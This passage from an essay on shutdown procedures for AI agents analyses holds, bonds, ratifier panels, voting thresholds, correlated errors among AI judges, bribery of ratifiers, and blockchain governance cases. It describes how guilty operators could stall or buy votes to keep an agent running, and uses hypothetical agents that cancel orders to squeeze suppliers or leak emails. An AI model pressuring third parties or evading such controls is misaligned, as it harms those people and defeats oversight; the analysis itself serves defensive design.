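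A hold before execution helps only people who hear about an action in advance, and the supplier learns of a cancellation when it arrives. Pinto therefore requires that the reporting period for such a hold begin with an event that can come before the action, such as the delivery of a notice. The notice also has to reach people by a route that the action doesn't close. Alice can't object to her account's suspension if she has to log in to that account to do it.

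Even a complaint that seems to arrive in time may come after the agent has acted. Suppose the complaint is accepted at 10:00:00 and the agent sends the payment at 10:00:01 by its own clock. If that clock is two seconds fast, the payment went first. Signed timestamps can't settle the order, because each one records only what a clock displayed. Pinto requires the system that carries out the action to number complaints and actions in a single sequence. If the complaint is number 52 and the payment number 53, the system blocks the payment. If the payment comes first, the complaint is too late for a hold, though perhaps not for a fence.

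Whoever controls that system must also agree beforehand to act on complaints. Otherwise a platform could advertise a right to a hold that nobody would carry out.

Pinto warns that an automatic hold could let cheap complaints block expensive or urgent actions. If the purchasing agent were recalling contaminated food, a rival's complaint could keep the food on the shelves for six more hours. Deposits, limits on the number of complaints and rules about who may file can reduce the danger, but the platform must set them before the action. Where a hold would be unsafe, Pinto recommends that a complaint trigger a fence or have no effect.

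Pinto specifies only one version of the proposal down to the byte, and in that version complaints have no effect. The test programs cover only that version. Holds and fences exist so far only as written rules.

### How much to stop

Each of Pinto's statements applies to a single action. An agent that has cancelled forty orders will probably cancel more, so a witness may want a broader stop. The table shows what a six-hour false stop would cost at four levels. It assumes that delayed refunds cost the wholesale firm $2 an hour, that losing the permission to cancel orders after dispatch costs it $20 an hour, and that 1,000 similar firms use agents based on the same AI model.

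| What stops | Cost of a six-hour false stop | What a guilty agent could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds for the disputed orders | $12 | Cancel other orders |
| Permission to cancel after dispatch | $120 | Put pressure on suppliers in other ways, such as refusing deliveries |
| The whole agent | $1,200 | Nothing, but similar agents keep running |
| Every agent on the same model | $1,200,000 | Nothing |

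Withdrawing the agent's permission to cancel would end the suppliers' losses, unless the agent found another way to squeeze them, and would cost a tenth as much as stopping the agent. It would also spoil the rival's plan, because the agent could still bid for the scarce shipment. A narrow stop therefore reduces both the damage from a false report and the attacker's gain, so a smaller bond is enough to deter the attack.

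If a report could stop every agent on the model, a reporter who posted a $3,333 bond could cause 360 times as much damage. Such a stop can still be right if the fault is in the model, as in OpenAI's shutdown after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI was stopping its own workloads and could weigh the loss against what it knew about the fault. A witness who has seen one agent misbehave rarely knows whether the cause is the model, the firm's instructions or a trick by a third party.

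Two bug reports about Base's proof system show how a broad stop can harm people outside the original dispute. Security researchers submitted them to a public bug-finding competition in April 2026, shortly before the system went live. Anyone who posts a result on Base deposits a bond, and a program called a verifier checks the proof. If a verifier turns out to accept contradictory proofs, a switch disables it.

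humbleservant (2026), in *74385 sc low bond permanently locked when proof threshold 2*, points out that there is only one switch per verifier, although many disputes share it. Suppose the system required both kinds of proof, and a result had received one when a different dispute disabled the verifier for the other. The result could never get its second proof, so the system could never settle the case or return the bond. Base's program had a refund after 14 days, but only for results without any accepted proof. In a simulation, the bond was still locked after more than ten years.

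New5paceXyz (2026), in *74546 sc low permanent bond lockup when proof threshold 2*, found a second way that a bond can become permanently locked. If someone challenges a correct result and someone else proves the challenge wrong, the refutation disables the shared verifier, and the honest party's bond stays locked.

Neither problem could occur on Base's live settings, which required only one proof, and the reports are classed as low severity. The second scenario also needs a verifier that accepts proofs of two contradictory results, which should happen only if it is badly broken. The researcher tested this with a stand-in that accepted everything. Disabling a broken verifier is sensible, but the designers gave pending cases no way to end without it.

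A shutdown procedure could have the same flaw. If a single AI model were checking the reports on 300 agents that were on hold, and someone took that model offline because of a fault, the agents would stay stopped and the witnesses' bonds would stay locked. Cases need a way to end that doesn't depend on the checker.

### Narrowing an agent's authority

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a system in which a stop can vary in strength. Each agent is listed on a public register without anyone's name, but is linked to a person or company that answers for it. Software outside the agent checks every legally significant act against the agent's instructions and contracts. It can allow the act, refuse it, refer it to the responsible person or pass it to another control system.

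If stopping an agent altogether would cause a large loss, AULA can instead reduce what the agent is allowed to do. It can also do this when an agent departs from its usual pattern but hasn't yet broken a rule. For example, if the purchasing agent normally cancels two orders a week and suddenly cancels ten in an hour, the software could require a person to approve every further cancellation. An AI component may recommend such limits, but it can only reduce the agent's authority.

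Narrowing an agent's authority can cause harm too. If the wholesale firm's warehouse floods and its agent is no longer allowed to cancel orders, the firm has to accept goods it can't store or break its contracts. Blycha and colleagues recognise that wrongful narrowing could put the responsible company in breach of contract, so they would have both parties agree in advance how far the authority can be narrowed.

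The strongest measure is to revoke the agent's authority entirely. This also invalidates the digital credentials of any helpers it has created, because theirs derive from its own, so nobody has to find the helpers one by one. Businesses in the system then refuse to deal with the agent or its helpers. The programs may keep running, and an unregistered copy can still do damage wherever nobody checks credentials.

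AULA is a design, and the simulations meant to measure its effect have not yet been run. It also relies mainly on triggers agreed in contracts, or on orders from the responsible person or an authority. The supplier could make such a trigger a condition of doing business. Someone whose private emails the agent has leaked has no contract with the firm and would have to persuade an authority to act.

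### Pauses that end by themselves

A credential in AULA is valid only for a limited time. A business that hasn't heard that an agent's authority has been revoked may keep accepting its credential, but only until it expires. If credentials lasted an hour, the agent would lose its authority within an hour even if notice of the revocation never arrived. But an innocent agent also stops if the system that renews its credential breaks down.

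Under an expiring hold, the agent starts again unless someone confirms the report in time. This protects the firm against a ratifier who is slow or has disappeared, but it also gives a guilty firm a reason to stall. If the hold lasts six hours and the ratifier asks for the agent's incoming messages after two, the firm only has to delay handing them over for four hours before the agent restarts.

Chess clocks, as in BoLD, would remove most of that advantage by pausing the countdown while the ratifier waits for the firm. If the firm took ten hours to produce the messages, the hold would last 16 hours, and the firm would lose another $2,000. If the ratifier asked the supplier a question and got no answer within an hour, the hold would end early. The ratifier would have to ask for specific records that the firm is likely to have, since a demand for something that doesn't exist would pause the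 countdown indefinitely. Capping the whole hold at, say, 24 hours would limit that damage.

The ratifier may need longer to decide than the firm can reasonably afford to keep the agent on hold. In that case, the agent could resume work after six hours, without permission to cancel dispatched orders, while the ratifier takes the rest of the week. At the rates in the table, a false report would cost the firm $1,200 for the hold and $3,240 for the other 162 hours, or $4,440 in total, compared with $33,600 for a full seven-day stop. If the report were true, the suppliers would be protected for the whole week, provided the agent could pressure them only by cancelling orders. How often reports are true determines whether even the six-hour hold is worth its cost.

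The bond also needs a time limit, or an honest witness could end up like the honest party in the Base reports. But refunding it whenever a case goes undecided for 14 days would help liars, who could flood the ratifier with reports and get their bond back for each one it didn't reach. A safer rule would refund the bond automatically only if the ratifier has stopped working, and send late cases to a substitute.

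## Who confirms a report, and by what majority

A six-hour hold is useful only if a ratifier can rule on the report in about six hours. Programs are the fastest ratifiers, but they can't judge why the purchasing agent cancelled its orders. People and AI models can try, but both can get it wrong.

### Six kinds of ratifier

The speeds and costs in this table are rough estimates because nobody seems to have compared these ratifiers on reports about AI agents.

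| Ratifier | Speed | Cost per report | Competence | Answers to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic rule | Seconds | Almost nothing | Only facts that a program can check | Whoever wrote the rule |
| AI judge | Minutes | Low | Can read emails and logs, but may share other models' mistakes | Whoever chose the model and its instructions |
| Standing committee | Hours, if members are on call | High, since members need pay for being available | Can build up expertise | Whoever appoints the members |
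| Randomly drawn jury | Days | Medium | Common sense, little technical knowledge | Nobody, once the case is over |
| Vote weighted by stake | Days | Low per voter, but there are many voters | Uneven, since few voters will study the evidence | The voters' own financial interest |
| Court | Days for an emergency order, often years for a judgment | Highest | Can hear both sides and demand evidence | Higher courts |

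A court can order the firm to hand over its agent's incoming messages, and it can bind an operator that never agreed to the procedure. In US federal courts, Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure normally requires whoever asks for a temporary court order to provide security, similar to the bond, for the other side's losses in case the order was wrong. But a lawyer could easily cost a small supplier more than the cancelled orders were worth.

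Jurors serve on only one case, so nobody can dismiss them for an unpopular verdict or hold them to account for a careless one. Nine jurors who each spend two hours on a report at $50 an hour cost $900, as much as the firm loses in four and a half hours of a hold. People who vote with their stake want to protect its value, which may not require protecting a small supplier.

### How many votes to require

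Suppose nine people decide the report about the purchasing agent, and each of them errs 10% of the time, independently of the others. If five votes stop the agent permanently, a false stop requires at least five errors. There are 126 ways to pick five people out of nine, so the chance of exactly five errors is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴, or 0.083%. Adding the chances of six to nine errors gives 0.089%. A missed violation also requires at least five errors, so it is equally likely.

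| Votes needed for a stop | False stop, if the report is false | Missed violation, if the report is true | Members who can block a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.089% | 0.089% | 5 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.83% | 4 |
| 7 | 0.0003% | 5.3% | 3 |
| 8 | 0.000008% | 22.5% | 2 |
| 9 | 0.0000001% | 61.3% | 1 |

Requiring seven votes instead of five prevents fewer than one false stop per 1,000 false reports, but causes 52 more missed violations per 1,000 true reports. The higher threshold could still be worthwhile if a false stop did far more damage than a missed violation, or if nearly all reports were false.

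If a stop needs k votes out of n, any k members can impose it and any n − k + 1 can block it. When five of nine votes are required, it takes five members to do either. When seven of nine are required, a rival who files a false report would have to corrupt seven members to stop an agent, but three are enough to save a guilty one. If votes are weighted by stake and a stop needs 70% of the stake, holders of slightly more than 30% can block it.

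Members who don't vote also make it harder to confirm a report. If two of the nine are asleep, all the others must agree under a seven-vote rule, and the chance of a missed violation rises from 5.3% to 52% (1 − 0.9⁷). Under a five-vote rule, it rises only to 2.6%. A committee that has to decide within hours therefore needs a low threshold or substitutes on call.

### When ratifiers make the same mistakes

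These figures assume that the members' errors are independent, but AI judges' errors are not. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one.

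Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a measured r of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges can't raise this number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

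The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, hardly more than the best single model (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

In the same tests, simulated panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answer.

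Suppose the nine ratifiers are AI models that all give the same answer for the same reason in 39% of cases, right or wrong, and vote independently in the rest. Each still errs 10% of the time. With seven votes needed, the chance of a false stop rises from 0.0003% to 3.9%, because a higher threshold doesn't prevent errors that all nine share. The chance of a missed violation rises from 5.3% to 7.1%. These figures depend on how the shared errors arise. If they arise because some cases are harder than others, the same correlation gives a false-stop rate of about 3%.

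Legal questions are closer to a ratifier's work. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. The correction matters less for ratifiers because they can only confirm or reject a report, so any two who are wrong about a case have made the same mistake.

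The effect is even stronger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

Kohli tested models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap even more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models, and among models from the same developer. Choosing judges from different developers does not reliably fix this. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different developers.

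A split among AI judges is still a useful warning that the majority may be wrong. When Kohli's panel disagreed, its majority was right only 63% of the time, compared with 91% when it was unanimous. A marketplace could let an AI panel extend a hold if it is unanimous, and have people decide split cases and all permanent stops. It could also test AI judges on planted violations, where it knows the right answer, and use the best judge instead of a panel.

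### A program with a committee behind it

Many rollups rely on a program that checks proofs and on a security council, a group of people who can overrule the program. Buterin (2025) calculates when the council makes a rollup safer in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*. He assumes that each member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", meaning that they approve wrong results and fail to approve right ones.

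If four of seven members can overrule the program, the rollup fails when at least four are broken, a chance of 0.27%. If overruling it takes six of eight, the rollup can fail when the program fails and at least three members are broken, since the rest can't correct it, or when six broken members impose a wrong result. The chance of three or more broken members is 3.8%, and the chance of six or more is 0.0023%. Without a council, the rollup fails whenever the program does.

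| Chance that the program fails | Rollup fails if four of seven can overrule | Rollup fails if six of eight can overrule | Rollup fails without a council |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% |

The four-of-seven council is safest if the program has more than a 7.1% chance of failing. If that chance is below about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000, the program alone is safest. Between those values, the six-of-eight council is safest.

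Buterin acknowledges that council members are not really independent, since someone could hack or coerce several of them in the same way. At least three of the eight should therefore come from outside the organisation that runs the rollup, since three is the minimum needed to block a six-of-eight decision.

Gathering six signatures in an emergency may take too long, so Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals by one or two weeks. A marketplace could likewise let one ratifier extend a hold and require five or seven votes for a permanent stop. A single bad ratifier could then do only temporary damage, as long as they could not repeat the extension.

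Several programs can also check one another. Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* combines zero-knowledge proofs, secure hardware and the usual dispute process. If the first two approve a result, it is final immediately. If only one does, the result becomes final after seven days, provided the dispute process clearly supports it. Three checkers that each fail 1% of the time, independently, would produce a wrong majority in 0.03% of cases. For AI agents, this helps only with violations that programs can check.

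Optimism, a large rollup, needed its human backup after introducing proofs that anyone could take part in. According to The Block's *Optimism Foundation disables permissionless fraud proofs, plans hard fork following security audits* (2024), the Optimism Foundation switched the proofs off two months after launch, and from then on only one trusted company could post results.

Mofi explains in *Upgrade Proposal #10* that three security audits had found flaws, two of them rated high severity. One would have let an attacker defeat a correct result by presenting a computation that ran one block too far. Nobody had exploited the flaws. The foundation held an emergency role that Optimism's security council could revoke, and according to a later post in the proposal's discussion, this power had been part of the original launch plan.

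The switch cancelled every pending withdrawal, and users had to prove theirs again. A withdrawal started six days before the repair would take 13 days in total. For future flaws, Mofi proposed switching to the trusted company before disclosure only if the flaw was cheap to exploit. Otherwise, the foundation could disclose the flaw at once and cancel individual disputes if anyone tried to exploit it. One participant in the discussion objected that a system often in its backup mode again depends mostly on the honesty of a few people.

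*Disclosing two fault proof system vulnerabilities* reports later flaws and describes a policy of assuming that the proof system contains bugs and keeping several ways to intervene. A program or AI model that ratifies reports about agents would need a similar backup.

### Committees that can only veto

EigenLayer lets people who have staked money on Ethereum pledge the same stake to other services, which may then slash it under their own rules. Its 2023 white paper proposed a committee of well-known community members who could veto a slashing, mainly to protect honest participants from faulty code in new services. Because the committee could not start a slashing, corrupt members could not have penalised innocent participants on their own, though they could have shielded guilty ones.

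When EigenLayer introduced slashing in April 2025, it let each service choose whether to set up its own veto committee or slash immediately. EigenLayer itself limits the damage from slashing by having participants set aside a separate part of their stake for each service, which no other service can slash.

Operators of AI agents could limit their exposure in the same way. If the wholesale firm let each marketplace suspend the purchasing agent only on that marketplace, a badly run committee could not stop the firm's whole business. However, a guilty agent could keep operating on other marketplaces until they suspended it too.

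### AgentCity's freeze and panel

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents with different owners work together under rules written into blockchain programs. Software freezes an agent that uses its tools more than 40 times or sends more than 120 messages during one task. It also freezes an agent if two separate measures both show that its output differs from its own recent work by more than two standard deviations.

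If the differences follow a bell curve, which Ruan and Zhang still have to verify, about 2.3% of normal outputs would exceed the limit. In tasks with eight steps, like one of their examples, a well-behaved agent would be frozen about 17% of the time (1 − 0.977⁸) if the software checked each step separately and the second measure always agreed with the first. The comparison would also miss an agent that had squeezed suppliers from the start, because its recent work would look the same as its earlier work.

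After a freeze, the software saves the agent's reasoning, tool use and messages for a panel of at least five people, preferably seven. The panel can release the agent, change its instructions, give the task to another agent or end the project. Members can't judge a case if their blockchain address is linked to an agent involved in it, although a member could have a secret second address. No member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row.

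The panel can record a freeze as a false positive. The agent is then not penalised, and the freeze no longer counts towards the limit of three in 20 minutes that stops the entire project. Ruan and Zhang recognise that an attacker could provoke three harmless anomalies to trigger this stop. They propose allowing agents with a good reputation up to six freezes, and doubling the 20-minute period after each emergency stop. Doubling the period would make the attack easier, because the attacker would have more time to collect the three freezes.

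Little of this is supported by evidence yet. A pilot with five agents and mock contracts showed that the simulation worked, but the main experiment, with 200 agents, had not produced results when the paper appeared. That experiment replaces the human panel with a program that follows fixed rules, which Ruan and Zhang admit makes its decisions more consistent than those of real people would be. AgentCity also has no role for an outside witness like the supplier, because its own software and reviewers raise the alarms.

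*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), an earlier working paper, sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation run through blockchain programs. Both versions still need someone to make the decision. AgentCity lists only two ways for a task to leave a freeze, and both require the panel to act, so if the panel never meets, the agent stays frozen.

### When nobody decides

A procedure needs a default for reports that nobody decides in time. Either the hold lapses and the agent restarts, or the stop becomes permanent. On a panel of nine, three absences are enough to free a guilty agent if the hold lapses without seven votes to confirm it, or to keep an innocent agent stopped if the stop becomes permanent without seven votes to lift it. Making the stop permanent by default also reverses the error rates, giving a 5.3% chance of a false stop and a 0.0003% chance of a missed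 violation.

A permanent stop by default would also make the rival's attack much easier, because the lie would succeed whenever the committee was overloaded, even if nobody believed it. A lapse rewards a guilty firm for delay, but pausing the countdown while the firm withholds evidence removes much of that advantage.

Existing systems often let temporary measures expire. Under Rule 65, a restraining order that a US federal court issues without notice to the other side expires within 14 days unless the court extends it or the other side agrees to an extension. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes an emergency pause on Optimism and related rollups that a central party can trigger and that expires automatically. Arbitrum One, by contrast, has no emergency pause outside the control of its security council's majority.

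There is disagreement over how much designers should prepare for a council that permanently stops acting. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on the forum of the rollup Starknet, argues that only rollups at the most advanced stage should have to protect users against this.

For most AI agents, a full stop should probably lapse into a narrower restriction, such as the ban on cancelling dispatched orders, while the case goes to a substitute ratifier. The restriction also needs an end date, because a forgotten restriction that costs the firm $20 an hour would cost it $14,400 in 30 days. If nobody decides the case, the witness should receive no reward and the operator should pay no penalty, because nobody has established whether the report was true.

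A lapse is harder to justify when the harm is irreversible, for example if an agent is publishing people's medical records. The hold could then continue while the report passes to a substitute. AgentCity has a similar rule for work that needs human approval. If the reviewers miss their deadline, the case goes to a backup group, and if that group doesn't answer either, the task fails. A shutdown procedure could reserve this stricter default for a short list of harms that the operator accepted in advance, so that a witness could not obtain it by exaggerating a lesser problem, such as a late delivery.

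## How ratifiers are bought or captured

Nine ratifiers who each err 10% of the time will nearly always reach the right verdict by simple majority, provided they want to reach it. Some may prefer the wrong verdict because somebody is paying them, or because the right one would reduce the value of something they own.

### Three kinds of agreement

Suppose each ratifier in the wholesale case earns $100 for reading the file and has deposited a $5,000 bond, which they lose if they are caught selling their vote. With a 20% chance of being caught, selling costs them $1,000 on average, so a ratifier who cares only about money will sell for slightly more than that. A permanent stop takes seven of the nine votes, so three can block it.

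An operator who wants ratifiers to suppress a true report has to buy three votes, for about $3,000. Running the agent saves the firm $200 an hour, so the firm recovers the bribe in 15 hours, even without counting the $100,000 deposit it might otherwise lose.

A false witness who wants ratifiers to stop an innocent agent has to buy seven votes, which costs about $7,000. The rival who earns $3,000 from one scarce shipment wouldn't pay that much, but a rival who gains $500 a day while the agent is off would recover the money in two weeks. The witness and the ratifiers could also extort the firm. A 30-day stop would cost it $144,000, so it might pay a large part of that to have a false report rejected.

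Ratifiers can also act together to protect their own holdings. Nobody has to pay them, so an investigator would find the holdings but no bribe. Suppose each ratifier owns $20,000 worth of the marketplace's tokens, and a verdict against its largest customer would cut the price by 10%. That verdict would cost each ratifier $2,000, twenty times the fee.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, work out how much money has to back a vote to make a false verdict unprofitable. If W is the total that the voters have deposited, α the share of the votes that decides the result and π the most that anyone could gain from a false verdict, the condition is

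αW ≥ π

If escaping a stop is worth $100,000 to the firm and three of nine votes can block it, the ratifiers need $300,000 in deposits in total, or $33,333 each. If a majority of five decides either way, $20,000 each is enough. This assumes corrupt voters always lose their deposits. With a 20% chance of exposure, the deposits would have to be five times as large.

The same deposits can't fully protect several cases at once. If nine ratifiers with $20,000 each were deciding ten such cases, five corrupt ones could sell verdicts worth $1 million and lose only $100,000 between them. Liu and colleagues therefore check each voter's deposit against everything it backs at the time.

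Spreading votes over more people can make them cheaper to buy. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) makes this argument for blockchains that rely on computing power. A small participant hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage. Suppose a false verdict would destroy $900,000 of value that all voters share equally. With nine voters, each would lose $100,000. If the others vote at random, one voter's choice decides the result 27% of the time, so a bribe has to exceed about $27,300, and a majority of five would cost about $137,000. With 9,001 voters, each would lose about $100 and decide the result 0.84% of the time, so a bribe of about 84 cents would be enough and a majority would cost about $3,800.

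### A bribe that nobody has to pay

Some voting systems have no independent way to check a verdict, so they pay voters for agreeing with the majority. This rule can produce honest votes because the truth is the most obvious answer for strangers to agree on. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, warns that voters may vote for a false answer if they see large token holders backing it.

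*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a more serious weakness, which Andrew Miller had discovered. P is the normal reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. Suppose the report about the purchasing agent is true and P is $100. The firm promises $110 to every ratifier who votes to reject the report, but only if the majority confirms it.

| | You confirm (true) | You reject, without the bribe | You reject, with the bribe |
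| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most others confirm | $100 | $0 | $110 |
| Most others reject | $0 | $100 | $100 |

With the bribe on offer, a ratifier earns more by rejecting the report, whatever the others do. If all nine reject it, the false verdict wins, the marketplace pays them their normal $100 each, and the firm pays nothing. The firm only has to prove that it could pay. At most four of the nine can vote falsely and still lose, so the firm can prove this by locking $440 in a program that pays out automatically.

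The table leaves out the case in which one ratifier's vote is decisive. If exactly five confirm and four reject, the report succeeds and the firm owes $440. None of the five gains by switching alone, because the false vote would win and the switcher would still earn $100. But the four who reject earn $110 each, so every ratifier would rather be one of them. Buterin considered letting voters coordinate on such a narrow split, which would make the briber pay, but concluded that each voter would still do better by voting falsely more often.

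Buterin gives no example of anyone carrying out the attack. Bitcoin mining has the same weakness in theory but has survived, perhaps because enough people behave honestly even when it costs them a little. A shutdown panel may have less protection, because the firm has a strong reason to try it and the ratifiers give up only $10 by refusing.

### Defences and their limits

Larger deposits increase what the briber has to promise. In a scheme that Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, voters in the minority lose more of their deposit when the vote is closer. With $5,000 bonds, the firm would have to promise each false voter up to $5,110 to cover the bond, the lost fee and the extra $10, or up to $20,440 for four voters. The firm still pays nothing if the attack works.

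A larger appeal panel can decide which members of the first panel deserve their pay. If panels of 9, 19 and 39 people might hear the case, the firm has to promise up to $3,520 at $110 a vote, instead of $440 for the panel of 9 alone. However, if voters expect the firm to win the last round, even by actually paying the bribes, they also have a reason to side with it in every earlier round, so corrupting many rounds may cost little more than corrupting one.

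Random selection works against bribes paid before the draw. If the firm has bought 30% of a large pool of ratifiers, a random panel of nine will include a bought majority of five or more only 9.9% of the time. But the panel will include at least three bought ratifiers 54% of the time, which is enough to block a stop under the seven-vote rule. Random selection doesn't protect against a public P+epsilon offer, because the offer applies to whoever is selected.

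Secret ballots make it harder for the briber to know whom to pay, provided ratifiers can't prove how they voted. Some systems hide votes only until everyone has voted, which prevents copying but lets the briber check them afterwards. If individual votes stay secret permanently, the marketplace can't penalise corrupt ratifiers, and someone has to count the votes honestly.

Buterin (2015), in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff*, points out that attacking many such systems costs nothing once the attacker is large enough to succeed. But if users can reject a corrupt verdict and continue with their own copy of the system, the attacker may be left with tokens that few people want. Such a split is disruptive, and suits a currency better than a shutdown procedure, because an agent can't be both stopped and running. The suppliers could move to a marketplace with a different panel, but by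 then the guilty agent would have escaped shutdown.

### The Ukraine contract on Polymarket

Polymarket is a website where people bet on real events. When a bet is due, someone proposes the outcome and usually posts a $750 bond, and anyone can dispute it by posting the same amount. Holders of UMA, a separate project's token, then vote. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), the votes are hidden at first, the process takes two to four days, and voters on the losing side lose part of their stake. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, about 1%.

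In March 2025, UMA holders voted on whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, a question on which people had traded about $7 million. Liu and colleagues say that no qualifying agreement existed, but someone proposed "yes", someone else disputed it, and the vote confirmed "yes". cryptonewz (2025) reports that an account called BornTooLate.eth voted "yes" with about 1.3 million tokens, which made it one of the five largest voters.

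Critics called this a governance attack, which UMA's supporters denied. Polymarket acknowledged that the result had gone against its users' expectations, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket refused refunds on the grounds that this was not a market failure, but said it would work with UMA to prevent a repeat.

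The sums don't clearly suggest a bribe. Coinlive reports that the account's tokens had cost over $2 million and that it had begun buying them more than a year earlier. The biggest winner on the contract made only about $55,000. Buying the tokens just for this bet would have made little sense, although their owner could use them again. None of these reports shows that the voter had a bet on the contract or paid anyone else.

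One large voter probably could not have decided the result alone. According to *SoK*, the five largest UMA accounts held 45.6% of the votes later in 2025, and the largest 13 were needed to pass the required 65%. Other voters must have agreed with BornTooLate.eth's reading, followed the expected majority to avoid a penalty, or been accounts with the same owner.

An attacker could have gained much more from some other contracts. Liu and colleagues examined 3,029 disputed contracts and found 24 in which the money that depended on the verdict exceeded the value, at the time, of the UMA stake needed to control the vote. An attacker would rarely hold every winning bet, so the full amount is an upper limit on the gain. But UMA's penalties add little protection, because the winning side defines the right answer, so a corrupt majority keeps its stake and the honest minority pays the penalty.

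UMA later introduced a version of its contract that can restrict who may propose an outcome. This addresses premature proposals, since voters ruled in 1,792 of 3,323 past votes that the proposal had come too early. The Ukraine dispute also began this way, so the restriction might have prevented it. But the same token holders still decide any dispute.

### Hyperliquid and the JELLY token

Hyperliquid is a cryptocurrency exchange where traders can bet on prices with borrowed money. On 26 March 2025, its user-funded vault was stuck with a large bet against a token called JELLYJELLY while its price was rising. The Defiant puts the vault's temporary loss at $10 million.

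The validators then voted to remove the token from the exchange and closed all bets on it at $0.0095. One of the accounts behind the trouble had opened its position at that price, according to FXStreet's *Hyperliquid escapes liquidity crisis following JELLYJELLY short-squeeze, delists token* (2025). The vault held a position of 392 million tokens and ended with a profit of $703,000. It would have lost about $10.3 million at $0.037555, the price Hyperliquid's foundation later used for refunds, so the choice of price was worth about $11 million to the vault.

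Hyperliquid said the validators had acted on evidence of suspicious trading, and its foundation promised to compensate everyone except the accounts it had flagged. AMBCrypto reports that Gracy Chen, who runs the competing exchange Bitget, called the forced closure at a favourable price "a dangerous precedent". Both views can be partly true, since the vote protected the vault's users from an apparent attack and also moved a loss from Hyperliquid's own vault to people who had bet against it. Refunds later returned some of that money.

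Hyperliquid's announcement gave no count of the votes. The exchange then moved delisting decisions onto the blockchain, where a delisting takes effect automatically once enough stake supports it. According to AMBCrypto, four validators belonging to the foundation tested the new system on 29 March by voting to delist another token. On-chain voting makes future votes visible, but validators can still vote on prices that affect their own money.

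### Sui's frozen funds

Thieves took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, on 22 May 2025. They moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum, but $162 million was still on Sui when its validators began ignoring transactions from the thieves' accounts, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*. This worked like a hold and took effect before any formal vote.

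The Sui Foundation organised a vote on whether to change the blockchain's software so that the stolen money could be moved without the thieves' signatures. Validators' votes were weighted by stake. For the change to pass, validators with more than half of the stake had to vote "yes" or "no", and "yes" had to win. The vote began on 27 May and ended two days later with 90.9% of the stake in favour. Coinlive reports that 1.5% abstained and 7.2% did not vote, which leaves about 0.4% against.

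The foundation had an interest in the outcome, because Cetus's plan to repay its users included a loan from the foundation, but it excluded its own stake from the vote. The change allowed only two specified transactions, and the money went to a wallet that needed four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the auditing company OtterSec each held two keys.

The Sui validators' vote to restore the stolen funds helped the victims, and nobody seems to have disputed the theft. But it also showed that validators can freeze an account and move its contents without the owner's consent. Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the vote to Ethereum's decision to reverse the theft from The DAO, a decision that split Ethereum's community. A dishonest majority could use the same power on an innocent account, and a panel that can shut down dangerous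 AI agents could likewise shut down harmless ones.

### Sky's emergency vote

On 18 February 2025, Sky, formerly MakerDAO, asked holders of its voting tokens to approve urgent changes to protect it from "potential governance attacks". Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) proposed letting MKR holders borrow against their tokens with $125 of collateral for every $100 borrowed, instead of $200. It would raise the limit on all such loans from 20 million to 45 million USDS, Sky's dollar token, and the annual fee from 12% to 20%. It would also cut the delay before approved decisions take effect from 30 hours to 18.

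The Maker DAO proposal passed the same day with little explanation, according to Chaos Labs (2025), which advises the lending service Aave on risk. Protos' *Maker DAO drama flares amid proposal to tackle 'governance attack'* reports that, according to the proposal itself, there was "very little likelihood" of a successful attack. A critic known as PaperImperium claimed that the forum had banned them during the debate.

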